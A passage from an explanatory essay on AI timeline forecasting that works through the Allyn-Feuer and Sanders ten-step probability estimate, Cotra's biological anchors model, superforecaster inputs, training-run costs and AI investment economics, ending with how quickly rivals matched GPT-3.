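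Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned the risk that artificial intelligence would overtake emulation. They studied emulation partly because it had a clear goal and looked achievable by extending existing technology, while nobody had a good measure of how far away artificial intelligence was. But a route that is easy to plan isn't necessarily the fastest, and artificial intelligence arrived before emulation.

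Other capabilities still depend on emulation. One of the roadmap's goals is a copy that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. A language model trained on someone's letters might imitate how they write, but it would lack any memories they never wrote down. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers using emulations to provide more human thinking that people can trust during the development of superintelligence. Emulations would have to arrive in time for that, and AI that matched their abilities might not be an acceptable substitute.

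In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) gives a general reason to forecast capabilities separately from the technologies that provide them. He argues that capabilities are probably easier to forecast over long periods, because the economic and other incentives to achieve them are stronger than the incentives to develop any particular technology. Buyers mostly care what a machine can do. For example, it's easier to predict how much computing a dollar will buy in 20 years than which computer architecture will provide it.

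The roadmap's forecasts support him. The price of computing stayed between the roadmap's two trends, at least by the H100 comparison. The roadmap also listed technologies that might replace conventional chips, including superconducting circuits, light-based computers and tiny mechanical rods. The increase in computing power came from silicon chips descended from graphics processors rather than from any of these.

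A capability is also more likely to arrive by a given date if there are several routes to it. With three independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of being complete by 2045, the chance that at least one is complete by then is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

Only a forecaster who knows about the other routes, or trusts that they exist, has this advantage. If she knows of one route and assumes there are no others, she will put the chance at 30 per cent. If she allows for unknown routes, she has to guess how many there are and how soon they might succeed. Bostrom's completion conjecture might make her confident that some route will eventually work, but it doesn't help her estimate when.

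Muehlhauser faced the same difficulty in 2015, when he confidently predicted that no machine would be able to do most human professions within ten years. He suggested a strict test, which required a machine to match the median worker in 95 per cent of occupations, and no machine had passed it by 2025. He used a kind of reasoning that estimates the earliest date for human-level AI by listing what current systems lack and imagining the shortest path to providing it. Such an estimate is a true minimum only if no shorter path exists, and he wrote that he had seen nobody base one on much more than gut feeling.

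## Ten steps to transformative AI: a forecast that multiplies probabilities

Sandberg and Bostrom listed the prerequisites of brain emulation but did not estimate the probability of meeting them all by a given year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made that kind of estimate for machine intelligence in general. They listed ten conditions, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get about 0.4 per cent.

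Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance at roughly 10 to 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI, and both thought AGI was likely to come eventually.

### A demanding definition

The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and read the definition strictly. The machines must be working on a large scale by 2043. An hour of their labour must cost no more than $25, including computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body if the job needs one. About 90 per cent of the world's workers earn less than that.

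The paper estimates how many chips and robots transformative AI would need by assuming that machines do a tenth of the world's paid work, or about a trillion hours a year. A machine as intelligent as a person could write best-selling books and advise governments and still not count as transformative if it cost too much to run. Someone who expects the first human-level machine in the 2030s could therefore accept much of the paper.

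| Condition | Probability, given the conditions above it |
|---|---|
| 1. Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| 2. They find a way for machines to learn faster than people | 40% |
| 3. Computing for one human-equivalent worker costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| 4. Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| 5. Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
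| 6. Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| 7. AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to stop | 90% |
| 8. War does not derail progress | 70% |
| 9. Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| 10. Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The condition about learning matters because people take 20 to 30 years to learn a complex job, mostly by trial and error. An AI cook that improves its recipe after every soufflé can't bake a hundred in a row any faster than a person can. If the algorithms arrived in 2035 and machines learned at the human pace, the machines would not be ready by 2043.

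### Why cheap computing gets the lowest estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start by estimating that the human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on a signal about once a second. They multiply this by roughly 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. In one experiment, researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single brain cell. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and they count the computation that determines whether it fires each time it could. Their estimate is at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

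In 2023, by their estimate, a dollar an hour could buy about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Running a machine that needed 10²⁰ would have cost

10²⁰ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = $250,000 an hour,

and one that needed 10²¹ would have cost ten times as much. The cost would have to fall at least ten-thousandfold.

Better chips could provide part of the fall. They give a 98 per cent chance of at least a tenfold improvement in computing per dollar, 48 per cent for a hundredfold, 8 per cent for a thousandfold and 2 per cent for ten-thousandfold. The machine might also need less computing than a brain. They consider ten levels equally likely, from 10¹⁶ operations a second or less up to 10²⁵ or more. At the lowest level a tenfold improvement in chips is enough, and each higher level requires another factor of ten, so

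chance of cheap computing = 0.1 × (0.98 + 0.48 + 0.08 + 0.02) ≈ 16%.

The grid is rather coarse. Five of its combinations come out at about $25 an hour, and the calculation treats all five as failures. Treating them as successes raises the estimate to 26 per cent.

The 46 per cent for chips and power comes from a similar grid. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that each wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, yields about 50 AI processors. They consider seven levels of need equally likely, from fewer than 100,000 wafers to more than a billion, and pair each with a number of large power stations. They are almost certain that industry could supply 100,000 wafers and one power station. They give it a 34 per cent chance of supplying ten million wafers and 100 power stations, and a 3 per cent chance for 100 million wafers and 1,000 power stations.

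Making ten million wafers over five years means two million a year, about as many advanced wafers as the world made in 2022. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, and investors may hesitate to spend a trillion dollars before they know the machines will work.

### What multiplication does to the answer

A long list of conditions produces a low number even when each one looks likely. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give

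0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

For an even chance that all ten steps happen, each would need a probability of about 93 per cent. Multiplying the paper's estimates gives the same result as ten steps at 58 per cent each.

| Change to the estimates | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Cheap computing at 80% instead of 16% | 2.0% |
| Cheap computing certain | 2.5% |
| Cheap computing at 80%; robots, chips and power certain | 7.2% |
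| Everything certain except cheap computing, robots, and chips and power | 4.4% |

Cheap computing has the lowest estimate, so correcting any other single estimate would raise the product by less. To get a forecast above 10 per cent, a critic has to disagree with several of the estimates, or with multiplying them together.

### Why the probabilities have to be conditional

Multiplying does not require the steps to be independent. For any two events A and B,

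P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The second factor must be the chance of B given that A has happened. This may differ greatly from the chance of B as things look today, especially if the same cause affects both.

Suppose a project has three steps, and there is an even chance that AI tools will make all the research easy. If they do, each step has a 90 per cent chance of success. If they don't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is

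0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

Success at the first step is evidence that the research is easy, so it raises the chance of success at the second from 50 to 82 per cent. Success at both raises the chance at the third to 89 per cent. Multiplying 50, 82 and 89 per cent gives the correct chance that all three steps succeed. Treating the steps as independent causes a far larger error when there are ten of them, because the separate chances multiply to 0.1 per cent and the true figure is about 17 per cent.

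The election forecaster Nate Silver made a mistake of this kind in 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each and put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be higher than 50 per cent.

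Dependence between the steps can also lower the overall probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect rapid progress towards AGI to make war and strict regulation more likely, because governments would fear unemployment or a rival's advantage.

### Do the ten steps leave out other routes?

A chain can also give too low a probability because it omits alternative routes, as a forecast based on brain emulation alone would have done.

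Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss both problems and say they avoided them. Their steps are generic, so "algorithms" covers any design, and they commit only to machines that run on conventional transistors. They also say their estimates are truly conditional. For example, their chance of a massive expansion in chip production would be much lower if they did not assume AGI was on its way. As a check, they apply the same method to 2100 and get 41 per cent.

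The check shows that the method can give a high probability, but not that its probability for 2043 is right. The reply is convincing for algorithms but less so for learning. If the algorithms arrived by 2030, machines would have more than a decade to practise, and many could practise at once and share what they learned. The paper includes learning from recordings, simulation and parallel practice among the possible solutions, but a machine with enough time would not need to learn faster than people. The calculation for 2100 drops that condition for this reason.

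The estimates are also less conditional than they look. In 63 per cent of the successful cases in the computing grid, the machines need 10¹⁶ operations a second or less. Such machines would probably be easier to train and to supply with chips. Yet the estimate for chips and power is based on a need for a billion wafers being at least as likely as a need for 100,000. Leaving out the three highest levels of need would raise that estimate from 46 to 79 per cent.

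The order of the steps is another problem. If companies have already built the machines, robots, chip factories and power stations by 2043, no war has stopped them, and there is no reason to multiply by the 70 per cent chance that war won't stop them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge in a footnote that a different order might make more sense for some steps. The calculation works if the disasters come first and all the technical estimates assume that none of them happens.

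The biggest disagreement is about whether early AI would help with the later steps, as in the example of the three-step project. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that it would help much before 2043. They point out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, but British income per person never grew by more than 1 per cent a year in the 18th century. They also argue that research on chips and AI is held back more by a shortage of money than of clever people. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved nearly twice as fast with the help of AI is some evidence against their view, although it concerns software, and a chip factory still takes years to build.

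### How the estimates of 2023 look now

The estimate for cheap computing looks too low. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test. Chips improve much more slowly, so most of the saving must have come from smaller models, better software and competition.

Language models also need far less computing than the paper's figure for the brain. A model that applies 100 billion parameters to each token, or piece of a word, does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, five million times fewer than 10²⁰. At $25 per million tokens, an hour of output costs $9. An AI agent costs more if it rereads long documents or runs multiple copies of itself at once, and no model can yet do nearly all human work. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 10 per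 cent chance that 10¹⁶ operations a second or fewer would be enough, and models already do a good deal of office work with much less.

Chip production has also grown faster than they expected. They put NVIDIA's data-centre revenue at about $4 billion a quarter in 2023 and called its growth of 50 per cent a year "blistering". Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) gives $89 billion for the quarter to July 2026. Revenue therefore grew about 22-fold in a little over three years, when growth of 50 per cent a year would have made it less than four times as large. Part of the increase came from higher prices, so the number of wafers has grown more slowly than revenue.

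The evidence on power is mixed. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 450 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2024, three times the annual rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. But they worried mainly about concentrating 10 to 100 gigawatts around a few data centres. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 0.95 gigawatts. Treating cheap computing, chips and power as certain would raise the product of the paper's probabilities to 5.4 per cent, so its conclusion now depends more on algorithms, learning, robots and politics.

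The 60 per cent probability for robots still looks reasonable. If a robot lasts 20,000 hours, its body can cost up to $200,000 without adding more than $10 an hour. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a humanoid robot from about $16,000, though it can't do most manual jobs. Production is much further behind. The paper's scenario needs 40 million robots a year, and the research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output would have to grow by about 56 per cent a year to reach 40 million by 2043. Some of those robots need not look human. Waymo's driverless taxis, one of the paper's examples of slow progress, were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025.

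Nobody can yet judge the estimate for regulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to act when machines that can think and talk became cheaper. So far governments have mostly held back. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026 is voluntary, and AI companies paused training that year by choice. But the estimate is about a world close to transformative AGI, where mass unemployment might change what voters want.

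Three years is also too short a period to test the estimates for war, pandemics and depressions. If the 30 per cent risk of a war that derails progress is spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of such a war in the first three years is only about 5 per cent.

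## The biological anchors forecast: investment sets the date

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their lowest estimate to the cost of running a transformative machine. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had earlier focused on the cost of training one. Her 2020 forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford enough training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. She defined transformative AI as software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She announced the forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned there that her numbers were "very much in flux".

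The forecast combines four estimates:

1. How many operations would it take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020?
2. How quickly will computing become cheaper?
3. How quickly will better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed?
4. How much will a developer spend on a single training run?

### Six guesses at the computing needed

Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so Cotra compared training a machine with the processes that produced the human mind. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a step-by-step summary, describes six such comparisons, or anchors.

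The lifetime anchor is the number of operations a brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, the total is about 10²⁴. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason is that developers had already used about 10²³ operations to train AlphaStar, a program that plays a video game, without any transformative effect.

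The evolution anchor counts the operations in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

Three more anchors assume a neural network that does about as many operations as a brain. For these,

training compute = F × H × n.

F is the number of operations the model does to process one second's worth of human experience. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. The number of such trials, n, grows with the size of the model. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait months. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 32 years, and Epoch AI reports that she regarded the horizon as the largest source of uncertainty.

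The genome anchor, finally, assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a long horizon.

| Anchor | Median operations, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
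| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Each median comes from a wide distribution. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the comparison with biology doesn't narrow the answer much by itself.

### What a developer can afford

The other three estimates are trends. In simplified form,

affordable compute = S × P × A,

where S is the number of dollars a developer will spend on the largest run, P is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is the gain from better algorithms since 2025. Cotra's inputs for year t were roughly

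S = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2.5), up to 1% of US GDP

P = 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((t − 2025)/2.5)

A = 2^((t − 2025)/h), with h between 2 and 3.5 years.

If h = 3 and US GDP grows by 3 per cent a year from about $24 trillion in 2025, then by 2050 spending has reached its ceiling of 1 per cent of GDP, about $500 billion that year. A dollar then buys 4.1 × 10²⁰ operations, and better algorithms make each one worth 320 of today's. The total is equivalent to 7 × 10³⁴ of today's operations, about twice the median for the 17-minute-to-12-day anchor, which becomes affordable in 2048.

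By the same calculation, a short-horizon network becomes affordable in 2040, a long-horizon one in 2059 and the evolution anchor in 2076. Cotra's full model slows each trend as it approaches a ceiling, so *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* gives about 2090 for the evolution anchor. Once prices and algorithms stop improving, affordable compute can grow only as fast as GDP.

Across all the anchors, Cotra's model gave about a 46 per cent probability that training transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. The probability reached 50 per cent in 2052, and she rounded her median to 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

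The forecast dates are when a developer could pay for the computing. Cotra thought the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when a shortage of data or the need for safety tests might delay it. She thought it would understate the chance late in the century, because researchers would probably have found another way to build it by then.

### What a tenfold rise in spending gains

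Suppose a government decides to spend ten times as much on a training run as any company would. Ten times the money buys ten times the operations, or log₂10 ≈ 3.3 doublings. Without the extra money, developers would have to wait for cheaper computing, which adds 1/2.5 = 0.40 doublings a year, and better algorithms, which add 1/3 ≈ 0.33. So

years gained = 3.3 / (0.40 + 0.33) ≈ 4.5.

A tenfold rise in spending therefore brings a given capability forward by four and a half years, compared with leaving the budget unchanged. A hundredfold rise brings it forward by nine years, and Cotra's path from $1 billion to $500 billion by about 12. The gain would be larger if prices and algorithms improved more slowly, because an unchanged budget would then take longer to reach the same capability.

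### Where the expected return comes in

Cotra based her spending path on what companies could raise. Each of the largest technology companies had $50–100 billion or more in cash and was worth close to $1 trillion. A company might borrow 10 to 50 per cent of its market value for a project that could transform the economy, so she thought such a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. She put the final training run, which would be only part of the project, at $100 billion. She based the ceiling of 1 per cent of GDP on the Manhattan Project, which cost 1.7 per cent of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost 3.6 per cent over its four peak years.

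If investors are economically rational, nobody pays for the largest training run unless its expected return covers the cost. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing, told Fortune (2024) that for a run costing 1 per cent of GDP, "the capabilities need to be quite good". Cotra didn't calculate that return to set her ceiling on spending. She suggested that a more detailed forecast could estimate how much a rational company would invest, based on the value of a transformative model and the share of that value the company could keep.

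Even a profitable training run may be worth postponing. At Cotra's rates, the cost of training a given model falls by about 40 per cent a year. A run that costs $100 billion now would cost $60 billion next year, so a company without rivals should go ahead only if having the model a year earlier is worth more than $40 billion. If a rival might take the whole market during that year, waiting is far riskier. Competition can therefore bring the date forward even if the model's value stays the same.

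### How superforecasters changed the result

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Some questions covered the inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered them. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their median answers into the model but keeps Cotra's estimate of the computing needed.

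| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ (3.8 × 10¹⁸ in her 2022 update) | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the need every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
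| Affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

The median date moved to about 2090, or about 2080 according to Hadshar in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The superforecasters did not forecast either date themselves. In a later survey, they gave transformative AI only about a 4 per cent chance by 2070, although that survey defined it more strictly, as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 per cent.

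Hadshar found that spending growth made more difference than any other input. In the simplified formula, with all the superforecasters' inputs and a thousandfold limit on algorithmic gains taken from Cotra's model, the anchor that became affordable in 2048 becomes affordable in 2080 instead. Replacing only the superforecasters' spending path with Cotra's moves the date to 2051.

The superforecasters mostly started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that the cost of the largest runs had stayed near $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. Their median implied that the most expensive run in 2050 would cost about $300 million.

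### The largest runs since then

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 in 2022 and spent roughly $40 million on chips and energy. It estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost about $490 million. These estimates are rough because developers seldom publish such figures, but by 2025 spending had almost certainly passed the superforecasters' forecast for 2050.

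Cotra did much better. She had expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, which at the price she assumed would have bought 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 cost about half as much to train, but each dollar bought more than twice as many operations as she had assumed, so the total was close to her forecast. After technology shares fell in 2022, however, she had come to think a billion-dollar run by 2025 was less likely.

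The later part of Cotra's spending path looks too slow. Training cost rose about 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, but she expected it to rise only about 1.3-fold a year after 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found even faster growth, about threefold a year, between 2009 and 2022. If the cost kept growing 2.4-fold a year from $490 million, it would reach 1 per cent of US GDP around the end of 2032, rather than in 2047 as on Cotra's path.

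But a newer model doesn't always need a larger training run. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Its explanation is that OpenAI got more improvement per dollar from extra reasoning training, which follows the main training, than from a bigger model. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because OpenAI could later scale up both kinds of training. Still, a forecaster who dated progress only by the largest training run would have missed the improvement in GPT-5.

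### Why $725 billion is not the price of a model

Total spending on AI is much larger than the cost of any training run. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the four companies' combined planned capital spending is up 77 per cent on 2025. The $725 billion is more than 2 per cent of US GDP. By Cotra's figures, the Apollo programme averaged 0.9 per cent of GDP a year at its peak.

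The money pays for buildings, power equipment and chips that will last for years. The companies will use them for many training runs, for experiments, for answering customers' questions and for ordinary cloud computing. Suppose a developer buys a cluster of chips for $16 billion, expects it to last four years and uses all of it for a three-month run. The chips' share of the cost of the run is then

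$16 billion × 3/48 = $1 billion.

The final training run may be a small part of even a developer's research budget. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work outside the final training of released models.

It's therefore misleading to compare $725 billion with Cotra's ceiling of 1 per cent of GDP, which applies to a single training run, though the capital spending does show that companies can raise such sums. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that pools private computing and invests the same share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo projects did at their peak. It estimates that, with political support and ample money, such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 400 times as many as Grok 4 used.

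### The estimate that went wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) concludes that Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. It relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's update to the model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient a year. According to Epoch AI's data, they improved by about 200 per cent a year, or threefold. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites a separate 2026 estimate that is also threefold.

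Effective compute, the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A ten-billion-fold increase takes 18 years at the slower rate and less than ten at the faster one. With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three and a half years because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on narrow tasks with clear tests. She admitted spending less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, used a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years. A threefold improvement each year means a halving time of less than eight months, so even his estimate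 was too long.

Faster algorithms make extra spending less important to the date. If they improve threefold a year, or 1.58 doublings, and prices fall at Cotra's rate, a tenfold rise in spending gains

3.3 / (0.40 + 1.58) ≈ 1.7 years

instead of four and a half. This calculation treats algorithms as improving for free, however. Researchers find better ones by running many experiments, which need chips, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress is really a return on investment. Spending also affects prices. Carollo and colleagues report that the demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, which means that twice the budget buys less than twice the computing. Cotra's three trends are less independent than the formula suggests.

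*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies to the retrospective that estimating how much compute AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Her method allows a rough test of the lowest estimate, the lifetime anchor. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations behind Grok 4 were worth about 1.2 × 10²⁹ in 2020 terms. That is 12 times the lifetime anchor's median, and Grok 4 hasn't had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The next anchor is about 800 times higher than Grok 4's adjusted figure, so nobody can yet judge the others. Astral Codex Ten argues that the mistake matters little, because keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days, hardly changes the model's date.

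That anchor also implies a cost. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it will rise from Grok 4's level to 3 × 10³⁴ in about five years, near the end of 2030. Better algorithms and cheaper computing would provide part of the increase. The rest would require spending about 190 times as much as on Grok 4, or roughly $90 billion on a single training run. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI gave Fortune a figure of the same order, $140 billion by 2030, and called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also makes continued growth conditional on developers' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

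### GATE: investment as a result of expected automation

Cotra had to supply the spending path herself. In GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of the economics of automation, the spending path is an output. The model works as a loop:

1. Each year the economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on better chips and software.
2. More hardware and better software raise the effective compute available for training AI.
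3. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
4. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest the next year.

A single imaginary planner chooses the division that gives people the greatest benefit from consumption over time, with less weight on later years. The planner invests heavily before automation arrives if automation would add enough output afterwards, and otherwise invests very little. Rapid increases in investment carry an extra cost because chip factories take time to build.

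On the default settings, the best choice is to invest roughly $25 trillion in AI in the first year. That is more than a fifth of the world's annual output and about 34 times the $725 billion that the four companies planned for 2026. The figure is so large because the potential gain is large. People worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year from work. If machines could permanently add output worth a tenth of that, $5 trillion a year, the gain would be worth $100 trillion today at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

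One explanation of the gap is that companies invest too little, because a company counts only the benefits it can charge for, while the planner counts benefits to everyone. Suppose a $1 trillion project would produce $10 trillion in benefits and its developer could keep 5 per cent. The developer would get back $500 billion, half of what it spent, so a rational company would decline the project even though society should want it. Cotra thought that companies were more likely to spend too little than too much, relative to the rational amount, because even very profitable projects can run short of capital.

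The other explanation is that the model assumes too much certainty. Its planner knows how much computing automation requires, while real investors are uncertain about this by several factors of ten. If they see a one in thirty chance of the expected benefits, that explains most of the gap without implying that they are making a mistake. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how investment responds to different beliefs about automation than for predicting how much companies will spend.

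### Spending beyond its return

Investors may also spend too much. JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that AI companies would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10 per cent return on the investment expected through 2030. That is equivalent to about $35 a month from every iPhone user. Companies have since raised their spending plans, so the revenue needed is probably higher.

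Developers' revenue is growing quickly but remains far below that level. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annual rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's at $40 billion in August. Their combined rate is about $105 billion, or 16 per cent of JPMorgan's requirement. If it doubled every year, it would reach $650 billion in a little over two and a half years. But the requirement applies to the whole industry, including chip makers and cloud companies, and developers pay some of their revenue to those companies.

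Continued revenue growth depends on how many firms use AI and how much they pay for it. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* found that business use in the United States was flat in late 2025. Carollo and colleagues found it growing rapidly by mid-2026, although most firms still used AI little or not at all.

Competition can push an industry's total spending up to the full value of the market even when every company calculates correctly, and beyond it when companies are too optimistic. Suppose four equally matched companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and the first to build the necessary model takes all of it. Each has a one-in-four chance, so each can justify spending up to $250 billion. Together they may spend the full $1 trillion, which leaves the industry no profit. If each company overestimates its chance at 40 per cent, it will spend up to $400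 billion, and together they may spend $1.6 trillion.

Such overspending makes the first machine arrive sooner, at least until investors notice their losses. If they then cut budgets by 90%, that would set progress back about 1.7 years at the recent rate of algorithmic progress, and longer if researchers also had to give up their experiments. Forecasters who extend the spending trend assume that no such correction will happen, but those who count only spending that eventually pays for itself may predict too late a date.

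### Whether profit selects the right kind of AI

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo question a different part of the investment assumption. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), they accept that profit influences which technologies companies develop, but argue that it favours machines that replace workers over those that give workers new and more productive tasks. One of their examples of the second kind is software that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil.

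Their argument partly concerns wages. Suppose a company pays $30 an hour to a worker who would produce $20 an hour in the next best job. A machine can do the work for $25 an hour, so the company saves $5 an hour by switching. But society spends $25 on the machine and gains only $20 from the worker's new job, so it loses $5 an hour. If the worker finds no other job, the loss is greater. Taxes can have a similar effect when they fall more heavily on wages than on equipment.

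Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame the priorities of a few large technology companies and the decline of government support for research with long-term benefits. They conclude that the market may neglect the more valuable kind of AI for a long time, since researchers tend to build on what others have developed.

They wrote before the current language models, which fit their distinction less neatly. A company can use the same model to replace a customer service worker or to help one answer harder questions. Which of these happens depends less on who pays for the largest training run than on which products companies build with the model. A government that taxed wages less or paid for teaching tools could still change which uses became profitable first. A forecaster who relies on rational investment to predict the order in which capabilities arrive therefore needs to predict tax policy and wages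 as well as the cost of computing.

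## From GPT-3 to open-weight models: how fast rival developers catch up

After one company develops a capability, its rivals can often match it for less money. The catch-up lag is the time between the first developer reaching the capability and a rival reaching it. Takahashi's assumption about diffusion implies that this lag stays roughly constant, which can be checked against the spread of language models since 2020.

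Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can test both kinds and look up their release dates. But open-weight developers are only some of the leader's rivals, and others may catch up sooner.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Two years later Ben Cottier studied how long other developers had taken to build similar models. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) summarises his work, which draws on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Seven of the nine resembled GPT-3 in design and purpose and were roughly as capable or more so.

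| Date | What happened | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | DeepMind produces Gopher, a better model | 7 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes a paper on Gopher | 19 |
| May 2022 | Meta releases OPT-175B, which researchers can download if Meta approves | 23 |
| July 2022 | Anyone can download BLOOM, a similar model from the BigScience collaboration | 26 |

The time to catch up therefore depends on who has to catch up and on how good and accessible their model must be. OPT-175B was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, and Cottier counted that as equal. If he had required a clearly better model that anyone could download immediately, the wait would have been even longer. He was 90 per cent confident that no such model existed in mid-November 2022, almost 30 months after GPT-3.

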